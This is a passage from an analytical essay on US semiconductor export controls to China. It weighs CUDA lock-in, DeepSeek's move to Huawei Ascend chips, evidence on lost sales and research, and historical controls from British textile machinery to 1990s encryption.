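These costs are largely engineers' time, and AI systems can now do some of that work. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had cut the work of preparing AMD's MI355X chips from up to 12 months to about three days, writing almost all the kernels itself. Downing notes in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) that the three days covered only the reading of prompts, for one model. The founder of the start-up Infinity told Business Insider that it had used AI agents to build a CUDA-like platform for another chipmaker, D-Matrix, in 10 hours. In the same report, Xu Bing, founder of the AI software company INT21, cautioned that people still need to verify and optimise such code.

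Ascend is a harder target than AMD's chips. *AgenticCANN* (2026) explains that AI models have seen a great deal of public CUDA code in training and almost none for Ascend. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tested an agent built to write CUDA kernels on 53 Ascend operations, with 20 checks for each. Using the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the agent passed 14.7% of the checks and completed none of the operations. The paper's own agent, which stores what it learns from running code on the Ascend chip, passed 85% with the same model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the CUDA agent passed 9% and the paper's agent passed 74%.

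So Chinese companies can already get much of this help from Chinese models if they build the right tools around them. The Shenzhen team also used an AI agent to speed up its slowest kernels. But a company that can move its software to Ascend cheaply can usually move it back cheaply too. Nvidia also uses AI agents to develop CUDA faster, which may preserve some of its lead.

### DeepSeek on Ascend chips

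DeepSeek began by running its models on Huawei's chips. Around the Chinese New Year of 2025, engineers from the two companies set up its V3 and R1 models on more than 3,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's cloud, according to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). DeepSeek still had a low opinion of Huawei's CANN software at the time. Industry sources told CSIS that the company expected Huawei's chips and software to take years to become a viable alternative.

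By late 2026 DeepSeek was improving that software itself. On 30 September it published Ascend versions of the low-level libraries it had released for Nvidia's chips. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the program that serves V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek says these chips handle substantial traffic. In a two-hour sample, the median reply began after 277 milliseconds and continued at about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). These are the company's own figures, for requests that could mostly reuse earlier computation, and they don't include the share of its traffic that runs on Ascend.

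Training is much less advanced. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running models but struggling with training. The Shenzhen team did only post-training, which adapts an existing model. Pre-training, which builds the model, is the larger task, and DeepSeek failed at it when it last tried on Ascend chips. Industry sources say that DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives 2027 as the target. If that succeeds, V5 would be the first leading Chinese model pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to 东方财富网.

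Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, forecast that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They call Huawei's ecosystem mature, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience. The difference is probably that Yu relied on Huawei's adapted software and an older chip, while DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own kernels for the new chip.

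Most companies are closer to Yu's position, but they can now use DeepSeek's code. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presented DeepInfer's release as a way to spare other teams the slow work of adapting their software. If that proves right, DeepSeek has already done part of the work other companies would need to do to switch.

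### Strong lock-in or weak

If Chinese developers depend heavily on CUDA, they will leave it slowly. They will keep their old Nvidia chips, rent new ones abroad or buy from smugglers before they rewrite their software, so Huawei will gain little at first. The export control also hurts them more, because Huawei's chips are worth less to developers who can't use them well. If they can easily do without CUDA, they can switch as fast as Huawei can make chips, but selling them more Nvidia chips does not keep them dependent. They would leave whenever Huawei's chips became good enough or Beijing told them to.

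One version of the ceding-markets argument avoids the inconsistency Cass complained of. In this version, CUDA is so hard to leave that Chinese companies would not have switched voluntarily, but the control forces them to pay the one-off cost of moving. Once they have software and staff for Ascend, they would have to pay again to return to CUDA.

Suppose now, in the earlier example, that a company uses Nvidia's chips because they are worth $2 million a year more to it than Huawei's. The control forces it to spend $7 million on moving to Huawei. When both governments allow sales again, returning to Nvidia would gain the company $6 million over three years. If it has let its CUDA software lapse and would have to spend $7 million to rebuild it, it stays with Huawei, and Nvidia has permanently lost a customer because of the control. If it has maintained a CUDA version, so that returning costs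 only $1 million, it goes back.

The claim that the loss is lasting therefore depends on how hard it is to return to Nvidia, which is probably easier than leaving. CUDA is better documented than Ascend's software, far more engineers know it, and AI models write better code for it. A company may also support both. DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as on Ascend, so DeepSeek can still return to Nvidia.

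*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) comes close to the consistent version of the argument. Castro, a vice president of ITIF, argues that customers who lose access to American platforms help pay for competing ones, and that Chinese companies now increasingly design products for Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's history supports the claim that restrictions force customers to switch. Shan and Patel attribute its partnership with Huawei partly to its inability to buy the compute it needs, though they also mention pressure to build a purely Chinese system. There is no comparable evidence yet that customers stay away once they can buy American chips again. ByteDance and Tencent, for instance, took H200s when Beijing let them.

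Those purchases are weak evidence too, since a company that is short of compute will take any chip it can run. A proper test would need a period in which both governments allowed sales and Huawei could fill its orders. The claim of lasting loss would be right if, during that period, companies that had moved to Ascend turned down Nvidia chips on terms that similar companies still using CUDA accepted. Earlier signs would include Chinese developers abandoning the CUDA versions of their software, or Nvidia having to offer former customers large discounts. Chinese companies' data centres abroad could provide a partial test sooner, because Beijing's import approvals don't apply there, though its informal guidance might.

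The dependence argument is strongest for training, where switching is still expensive and no leading Chinese developer has done it fully. Selling China more training chips might delay the switch by reducing the pressure to attempt it. The delay would last only as long as Beijing allowed it, and in the meantime the chips would give Chinese developers compute they could not otherwise get.

### When a government orders the switch

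A company weighs the cost of switching chips against its own savings, but a government can change both. It can pay to rewrite software, punish companies that buy foreign chips, or forbid the purchases. It can also solve the problem in Arthur's example, where nobody adopts the better technology because nobody else has. If Beijing orders thousands of companies to buy Huawei's chips at once, each can expect the others to write software for the same hardware.

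Before the chip controls existed, the Central Office of China's Communist Party told government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years, under a policy known as "3-5-2". Huawei was preparing to supply them with an AI chip that TSMC would make in 2020. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei could not meet the demand, and Nvidia benefited, according to CSIS. A government order can make customers leave foreign suppliers they are locked into, but domestic suppliers still need access to factories that can make the replacements.

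State orders also complicate the evidence on whether lost customers return. Castro himself notes that Chinese government agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers after Washington relaxes its rules. If a company stays with Huawei because of that opposition rather than its past software investments, making it easier to switch won't bring it back. Uninterrupted sales wouldn't have made Nvidia's position safe either, because Beijing could have given the same order to companies still using CUDA.

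Beijing prefers domestic chips but has made exceptions. Analysts linked the few H200 imports it allowed in 2026 to training, the work for which Huawei's software is weakest, so Chinese officials seem willing to depend on Nvidia for training for now. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, officials will have much less reason to make such exceptions.

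## Whether lost sales weaken the restricted industry

The "weaker innovation" step of the ceding-markets argument is that when customers leave Nvidia for Huawei, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for research. A new chip costs roughly the same to design whether its maker sells one million or ten million, so a company with more customers can afford more research. In 2020, the consultancy BCG called this a "virtuous innovation cycle" and warned that if American companies lost their global lead, it would reverse into a "downward spiral" of shrinking sales and profit margins. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral".

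In the early 1980s, American chipmakers made more than half of the world's chip sales. They then lost 19 points of market share, largely to Japanese competitors, but were back at 50% by 1997, according to the *2025 Factbook* (2025) of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body. So losing the lead need not cause a self-reinforcing decline, although in that case no government had barred the companies from their largest foreign market.

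### From revenue to research

Blocked sales reduce a company's revenue only if it can't sell the same goods to someone else. Suppose Nvidia can have 6 million chips made in a year, buyers outside China want 5.5 million, and Chinese buyers want 1 million. A ban on sales to China blocks orders for 1 million chips but reduces Nvidia's sales by only half a million, from 6 million to 5.5 million. If buyers outside China want 7 million, the ban doesn't reduce its sales at all.

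Nvidia seems to be close to that last case. Its revenue was about $5.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022, the month the chip controls began, and $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about double the year before. Licensed data-centre sales to China made up only about 2% of revenue in the 2026 quarter. The company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre chips to China, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

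The controls may still have cost Nvidia money. With firm Chinese orders, it might have reserved more factory capacity years ago and sold more chips in total. Chips made for China, such as the H20, are also harder to sell elsewhere.

Lower revenue directly reduces research only if a company is short of cash, and Nvidia isn't. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research.

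Losing a market can still reduce research at a rich company, because each project has to pay for itself in future sales. Suppose a new design costs $10 billion and would earn $15 billion, $3 billion of it in China. Without China it would still earn $12 billion, so the company goes ahead. If the design would earn only $11 billion, again with $3 billion from China, losing that market would leave $8 billion, which is less than the design costs. The ban therefore stops the least profitable projects first. When the rest of the market is growing as fast as it has since 2022, few projects are likely to depend on sales in China.

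A government can also replace some of the lost money. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the chip industry in the CHIPS Act of August 2022, two months before the controls. But most of this was for building factories, and Nvidia has none, so the subsidies went largely to companies other than those that lost AI chip sales.

### ITIF's model

In November 2025 ITIF estimated how much research American chipmakers would lose if they could sell nothing to China. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* starts from SIA's figures for 2024, when world chip sales were $630.5 billion. China bought 24% of these chips, and American firms supplied 50.7% of what China bought. The calculation is

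$630.5 billion × 24% × 50.7% ≈ $76.7 billion of lost sales

$76.7 billion × 17.7% ≈ $13.6 billion of lost research

ITIF rounds the result to $14 billion. The 17.7% is the share of revenue that American chipmakers spend on research, and ITIF holds it constant. It also ran the model for smaller losses:

| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost American sales | Lost research | Mainland Chinese firms' gain |
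|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full decoupling) | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 10% (Entity List only) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

The $77 billion figure is for a ban on every American chip, including those in cars and washing machines. ITIF acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that the actual controls are much narrower. But the figure leaves out sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, which the controls had already stopped by 2024.

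The assumption that research stays a fixed share of revenue matters just as much. ITIF calls it conservative, arguing that the share would normally fall when revenue does. But in the worst slump in SIA's data, in 2001 and 2002, the share rose because research spending did not fall as fast as sales.

The latest figures also suggest that research spending responds weakly to revenue. American chipmakers' sales rose from $318 billion in 2024 to $425 billion in 2025, while their research spending rose from $70.0 billion to $76.8 billion, according to SIA's Factbook and LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). That is about 6 cents of extra research spending for each extra dollar of sales. If research spending fell at the same rate, losing $77 billion of sales would cut it by about $5 billion, roughly a third of ITIF's estimate. But one boom year is weak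 evidence, and research spending may rise later in response.

Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from controls on AI chips, spent 8% of its revenue on all operating expenses in the latest quarter, less than half the 17.7% that ITIF applies to research alone. But SIA reports $70.0 billion of research spending for 2024, which is 22% of sales, and at that share the lost research would be $17 billion. ITIF took its percentage from a comparison of countries that uses different data.

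ITIF also assumes that foreign rivals replace every lost sale. For each type of chip, it removes the United States from the market and scales up the other countries' shares until they add up to 100%. If American firms hold half of a market and Korean firms a fifth, ITIF assigns the Korean firms two fifths of the lost American sales. This rules out shortages, which Chinese AI developers do face. ITIF also assumes that Washington will not use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Washington had already used that rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

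Scaling up existing shares gives odd results for AI chips. American firms lose $26.3 billion of sales in logic chips, the category that includes AI accelerators. European firms gain $6.8 billion of this and mainland Chinese firms only $3.8 billion, even though Huawei is a serious rival to Nvidia in accelerators and no European company is.

In total, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9.1 billion of the $77 billion in this model. South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, mostly in memory, and nearly all the rest goes to Europe, Taiwan and Japan. This counts against Huang's argument that the controls strengthen China, though someone who worries about American jobs may not care which foreigners gain.

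The effect on the technical lead also depends on how much rivals spend on research. Chinese chip firms spend 9.2% of their revenue on it, according to SIA's comparison of countries. At that rate, their extra $9.1 billion in revenue would pay for about $0.8 billion of research. American firms would still spend about 12 times as much as Chinese firms, down from about 22 times. These ratios overstate the American lead because they exclude research that the Chinese state pays for directly.

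### Suppliers whose customers joined the restricted lists

Unlike ITIF, which calculated what might happen, Crosignani and colleagues measured what happened to American companies when BIS restricted their Chinese customers. They identified 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers in many industries. For each event, they used the supplier's past share prices to estimate how its shares would normally have moved with the market, and counted any difference from that estimate as an abnormal return.

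In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. That total combines events spread over more than a decade. It reflects investors' expectations, including any fear of further restrictions, and does not measure lost sales.

The economists also studied the companies' accounts from three years before a restriction to three years after it. They compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but not to restricted customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks lent them less and charged them higher interest.

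The suppliers' capital spending, on things such as buildings and machinery, did not fall significantly. Crosignani and colleagues infer that the restrictions did not change the companies' long-term investment opportunities much. The result also suggests that companies protect long-term investment when sales drop. The analysis of the accounts confirms that restrictions reduced suppliers' revenue, but it does not include research spending, so it can't show whether research fell as a result.

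One finding supports the critics of export controls more than the headline numbers do. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, so a narrow rule can reduce sales that it does not forbid. They ended 50–75% more of these relationships than similar companies did, and began 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unrestricted customer would resell the goods to a restricted one, which could put the American supplier in breach of the law.

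The accounts may slightly overstate the damage. The economists left out 17 cases in which a supplier's share price reacted more to a later restriction than to the first one, which skews the sample towards companies that suffered early. They report similar but less precise results with these cases included.

People also misquote the $130 billion. *Collateral Damage* presents it, along with the 2.5% fall, as the market's reaction to the chip controls of 7 October 2022. It is the estimated effect of 250 restrictions on individual customers, nearly all imposed before those controls. The memo's figures for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, are more relevant to the chip controls. The index fell 8% after the October 2022 announcement and 3% after the update a year later, and then recovered.

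### Research at 30 chip companies

Another CSIS paper, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, looks directly at research by the 30 companies in the same index, which are from the United States and allied countries. It uses transcripts of their investor calls to judge which of them the controls had affected, then compares their research spending in the two years before and after each restriction.

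After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% at both the companies affected by the listing and the others. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. The paper finds no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation, and no manager reported such harm in the calls after the Huawei listing.

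The 68% figure is weak evidence about the effect of the controls, because the companies they affected sell advanced AI chips and so also profited from the AI boom. The paper gives the boom, along with government subsidies, as a likely explanation. The Huawei comparison is more useful because it covers 2019 to 2021, before the boom in generative AI. Over those two years, the affected companies did as well as the others in research spending and better in patents.

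In both periods, the sample includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it omits any that had shrunk enough to drop out by then. The sample is also small, and because the result is an average of percentage changes, one fast-growing company can move it. The paper is reasonable evidence against a collapse in research, but it could easily miss a loss of 5% or 10%.

This result is compatible with Crosignani and colleagues' findings. A supplier can lose 8.6% of its revenue and cut jobs while keeping its research going, at least for a few years. Neither study would detect damage to research that appears only after a company has gone without a market for much longer.

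### Exports that did not fall

*Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024) found no clear evidence that the controls reduced trade. The economists used monthly figures for American exports from 2017 to 2021, covering more than 9,000 products and 231 destinations, to test whether the controlled products sold worse in China than in other countries. Customs codes don't correspond to the categories in the export rules, so they matched the two in six ways, some by hand and some with language models. Five of the matchings showed no significant effect. The sixth showed slightly higher exports of controlled products to China, though the evidence was weak. China's tariffs on American goods did reduce exports.

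The study might miss a real loss for several reasons. Its broadest matching marks 29% of all product codes as controlled, whereas only 0.7% of American exports to China in 2022 needed a licence from BIS. Most of the trade it counts as controlled was therefore free to continue. The list of matched products also changed little from year to year, so the economists could not compare sales of the same product before and after a control. If China buys a lot of high-technology goods, controlled products will appear to sell well there whatever effect the controls have.

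For chips, the study's largest gap is that customs figures count only goods that leave American territory. The United States exported $57 billion of semiconductors in 2024, while American chip companies sold $318 billion worldwide. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, so a cancelled order from China may not change American exports at all. The data also end before October 2022. The study therefore shows that the controls of 2017–21 were too narrow to affect trade as a whole, roughly as Washington intended, but it doesn't measure what the later controls cost Nvidia.

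*Collateral Damage* gives one figure from after 2022, for chipmaking equipment. American companies exported $5.9 billion of it to China in 2023, about 8% less than the year before. Exports of advanced machines could have fallen by more than that, because Chinese companies may have bought more of the older machines that Washington still allowed.

### BCG's forecast of 2020

In a report commissioned by SIA, BCG made a forecast that is now old enough to check. It estimated that if the existing restrictions on Huawei and other listed Chinese companies stayed in place, American chipmakers could lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16% of their revenue over the following three to five years. Under a complete ban on sales to China, they would lose 18 points and 37%, and South Korea would probably overtake the United States within a few years.

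American firms had 45–50% of the market at the time, so the milder forecast implied a share of 37–42% by 2023–25. In 2024 the actual share was 50.4%, and South Korea's was 21.1%. In 2025 the American share reached 53.4%, the highest since 1984. The forecast was too low by at least 11 points in its final year. Washington had gone well beyond the restrictions that BCG assumed, which should have made the loss larger. It put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and began controlling exports of AI chips in 2022.

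BCG had some evidence for its pessimism. In each of the three quarters after the Huawei listing, the median revenue of the largest American chip companies was 4–9% lower than a year earlier. But 2019 was a bad year for chipmakers everywhere, so the listing may not have caused all of the drop that BCG used as a guide to the next five years.

A defender of the 8-point loss could reply that American firms would have had an even larger share without the restrictions. That share would have to have been about 61% in 2025. Huang's $50 billion estimate of the Chinese market allows a rough check. If Nvidia had sold that much more in 2025, the American share would have been about 56% if none of those sales came at a rival's expense, and about 60% if all of them replaced sales by foreign companies. Even a generous reading of Huang's figure therefore implies a loss of 3 to 6 points, and only if Nvidia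 could have made the extra chips.

American chip firms have become less dependent on sales to China. In 2022 Chinese buyers made 31.4% of the world's chip purchases and American firms supplied 53.4% of those, so American sales in China were about 17% of the world market. By 2024 that share had fallen to 12%. SIA attributes China's smaller share of purchases both to export controls and to faster growth elsewhere. American firms kept about half of world sales over those two years because they sold more to buyers outside China.

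The AI boom is the main reason for that, and it prevents a clean test of the forecast. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57.0 billion, including networking equipment and complete systems. That is more than half of what the American chip industry sold in an average quarter that year. If Nvidia accounted for $150 billion of the industry's $425 billion in 2025, the other American firms had about 43% of the market excluding Nvidia's sales, which is below the 45–50% that BCG started from. Nvidia was too small before 2020 to have changed that starting figure much.

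So the rest of the industry may have lost several points of market share, as BCG predicted, while one company more than made up for it. Intel's manufacturing problems and the growth of South Korean memory sales could account for much of that loss, so it wouldn't show that export controls were the cause.

The AI boom also protects research budgets. ITIF projected that American chipmakers would spend about $72 billion on research five years after 2024 if they kept the Chinese market, and the chipmakers passed that figure in 2025. A sharp fall in spending on AI data centres would better test the argument that lost revenue weakens the industry. Nvidia would then have spare factory capacity, so each order it could not accept from China would be a lost sale, and it would have less money for research and payments to shareholders.

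## What happened under earlier technology controls

The AI boom hides much of what the chip controls have cost American industry, but enough time has passed to judge older technology controls. Five are especially useful: Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, the Western allies' joint controls on the Soviet bloc, American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, American limits on encryption software, and the American refusal to sell armed drones to most countries. The important questions for each are which countries joined the control, whether anyone else could supply the goods, how much market share the restricted firms lost and for how long, and whether the control delayed its target.

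### British textile machinery, to 1843

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of frames for knitting stockings. During the eighteenth century it extended the ban to newer textile machines and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. No other country took part, but at first that hardly mattered because nobody else made comparable machines. By 1841 France, Belgium, Switzerland, Saxony and Prussia all had large machine-building firms.

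Parliament had weakened the ban in the meantime. From 1824 it let skilled workers emigrate, and from 1825 the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, licensed exports of the heavy machines that prepared fibre but not the lighter ones that spun it. Firms could export machine tools freely. James Emerson Tennent, the member for Belfast, complained in 1841 that Britain was giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*.

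The machine-makers, who wanted the ban repealed, estimated that smuggling out the equipment for a cotton mill cost an average of 25% of the equipment's price. In 1843 William Gladstone, who ran the Board of Trade, told the Commons that foreign machines cost 20–30% more than British ones of the same quality. The two figures are consistent because a Belgian builder could charge about a quarter more than a British one before customers turned to smugglers. The ban therefore worked like a tariff of roughly 25%, giving Belgian machine-makers the protected home market that Huang warns of.

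According to Hansard, Gladstone blamed Britain's ban on exporting machinery for the growth of Belgium's machinery exports from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though he conceded that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Belgium's exports averaged £146,000 over the latest five years. *The West Yorkshire Textile Engineering Industry, 1780-1850* (Cookson, 1994) recounts a machine-maker's testimony that Belgium had won a Mexican order worth £70,000 to £80,000 because of the ban. Machine-makers promised Gladstone that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 of orders, ten times what it would otherwise get.

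The promised boom is hard to find in the trade figures. Britain was already legally exporting £253,000 of machinery to Europe in 1840. In 1851, eight years after Parliament repealed the ban, it sold £252,000 of machinery to France, Belgium, Holland and the Hanseatic ports, by Cookson's figures. The two totals cover different countries and perhaps different goods, so they don't prove that exports failed to grow. But Cookson thinks the effect of repeal is easy to exaggerate, because exporters had widely evaded the ban. In her view, Yorkshire's machine-makers went abroad mainly because demand at home was slowing.

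Belgium's gains did not last either. Gladstone reported that Zurich's workshops had stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules on exporting it, and that Belgian machine-makers were also complaining of British competition. In 1913 Britain exported £8.3 million of textile machinery and imported less than £0.4 million, according to Hansard (1922).

Whether the ban delayed foreign manufacturers depends on the period. Juhász thinks it helps explain why France had so few spinning machines in 1790. By 1843 it hardly affected them, as Gladstone's arithmetic showed. Without the ban, a foreign mill would still pay about 10% for carriage and 10–15% in import duty on a British machine, so it would save only 5–10% of the machine's price. Machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished goods, so the saving was only 0.25–0.5% of that value. Tennent estimated greater damage,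 citing a linen mill in Ghent that had cost £8 per spindle when one in Belfast cost at most £5. But the Ghent building had room for 50% more spindles, which inflated its cost per spindle. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used a committee called CoCom to agree on a common list of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Computers were among the most important. No large producer outside CoCom could supply them, so the Soviet Union had to build its own, smuggle them in or do without.

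At the end of the 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, which had reached its first customers in 1965. The copies went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation. Soviet computers never caught up and never won a significant market in the West. CoCom's export controls don't fully explain this. A country that copies finished designs will always lag behind, and Soviet factories also struggled with the quality of unrestricted goods.

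Better evidence of delay comes from Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained in the early 1980s. They show that Soviet collectors met only about a third of their requirements for Western technology each year, although about 70% of what they did acquire was under some form of control. Intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow paid at least twice the market price for goods it obtained illegally. An expert panel presented this evidence in *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 National Academies report. The panel judged that the controls slowed Soviet acquisitions and made them more expensive but rarely stopped them. Nobody knew how much this had delayed Soviet weapons.

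The Defense Department, which favoured strict controls, had tried to put a dollar value on their benefit. Its experts selected 79 rejected export applications and estimated that approving them would have saved Moscow $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. They ignored the possibility that buyers refused by Washington could turn to other suppliers. The panel asked for the data behind the estimate but didn't get them.

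The panel's own figure for the cost to the United States became famous. Its consultants, Quick, Finan & Associates, estimated a loss of $9.3 billion in 1985:

| Part of the loss | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to other Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of refused licences | 0.5 |
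| Lost profits on sales by foreign affiliates | 0.5 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole $9.3 billion as lost sales, but only $7.3 billion of it was lost export sales. These lost exports equaled about 12% of the $62 billion of controlled civilian goods that American companies exported that year. The panel also said export controls were not a leading cause of the recent decline in American high-technology trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

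The consultants compared the actual system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same rules. Their total therefore measures what America lost by being stricter and slower than its allies, and leaves out the cost of the controls they all shared. Four fifths of the lost sales were to friendly countries, whose companies also needed American licences and could avoid them by buying elsewhere. One American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 laboratory instrument to a medical institute in Eastern Europe, while a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Eastern bloc.

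The panel also surveyed 170 companies. Of these, 52% reported losing sales in the previous year mainly because of the controls, and 38% said existing customers had told them they wanted to move to non-American suppliers. These figures are based on the companies' own impressions. The panel observed that customers rarely explain why they choose a supplier and that firms keep no statistics on lost sales.

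CoCom therefore gives the ceding-markets argument some support, but the lost sales went to America's allies. The Soviet computer industry, the rival the controls were meant to hold back, gained no foreign market from them. But allied governments were not always reliable partners. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, Lichenstein (1987) cited such revelations in defence of strong American controls.

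### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1981–82

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made American designs under licence.

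Western European governments wanted the gas and the pipeline work. The Congressional Research Service (1982) said orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might total $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, enough to decide whether some industries prospered or fell into recession. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

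Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, became the standard example of the damage. In mid-1981 it was seeking a licence to sell the Soviet Union 100 pipelayers, which lower pipe into trenches (Bremer, 1981, *National Security Council Meeting on June 30 on East-West Economic Relations*). By early 1982 the Soviet Union was discussing a contract for 150 with Komatsu of Japan. "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu," a Caterpillar spokesperson told the Multinational Monitor (1982). General Electric also had to stop work on a $175 million contract for turbine parts.

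American firms lost almost all of this one market. The United States was the leading foreign supplier of Soviet oil and gas machinery in the mid-1970s, but by 1983 its share was below 0.4%. West German, Italian, French, British and Japanese firms together had more than 70% of that year's purchases, which were worth nearly $1.7 billion. These figures come from a paper at the Reagan Library, apparently by the equipment industry, which was seeking help when drilling in the United States had collapsed. Sales in 1983 also partly reflect orders placed during the sanctions, so they are weak evidence of whether the Soviets would have returned to American suppliers later. The United States had also required licences for such equipment since 1978, well before the sanctions, so some of the decline may date from then.

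Caterpillar lost an estimated $1 billion between 1982 and 1985, but a weak economy, a strong dollar and cheaper Japanese machines hurt the whole American industry in those years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Bulldozers Crawl Back*. Caterpillar also had a strike of nearly seven months. By 1990 it held 35% of the world market for construction equipment and at least half of the market for larger machines, according to an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cat Lands on Its Feet in Competitive Global Marketplace*. Komatsu had not displaced Caterpillar outside the Soviet Union, whatever it gained there.

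The sanctions did little to delay the pipeline. Gas began to reach Western Europe around the start of 1984, roughly on schedule. The CIA judged in *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) that the sanctions had made finishing the pipeline a matter of national prestige, so they may even have made Moscow more determined. Reagan also meant the sanctions as a protest over Poland, a purpose they could serve without delaying the pipeline.

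### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export ordinary software only if its keys were about 40 bits or shorter. Americans could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

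American officials wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals whose messages they hoped to read. Other Western governments controlled encryption too, but many had looser rules. Programmers could also write encryption software without a factory, and mathematicians had published the main methods. In *Testimony by Stephen T. Walker* (1993), Walker, the president of an American security company, told a House subcommittee that the US controls penalised American software firms without keeping good encryption off the world market.

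The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 computer companies including IBM and AT&T, estimated that the encryption controls could cost American firms $60 billion in 2000, or 30% of the $200 billion of computer systems they expected to sell that year. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion from 1998 to 2002, according to a Stanford University student project. That averages $7 billion to $19 billion a year, roughly an eighth to a third of the Project's figure for 2000. Both forecasts included much more than encryption sales. The institute also counted networking equipment and other sales that it expected to fall if people trusted electronic commerce less.

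A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. It also found foreign companies advertising that American products might involve red tape and weak encryption. The survey is good evidence that buyers had alternatives, but a count of products does not measure sales, and some of these products may have sold almost nothing.

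In January 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most of the controls, so nobody can check the forecasts for 2000 to 2002 directly. American companies still led the world in operating systems, browsers and network equipment afterwards. Foreign rivals had mixed results. Israel's Check Point did well in firewalls. The controls may have helped it, but it also had a good product early in a new market. Ireland's Baltimore Technologies, one of the companies the survey highlighted, had nearly collapsed within a few years.

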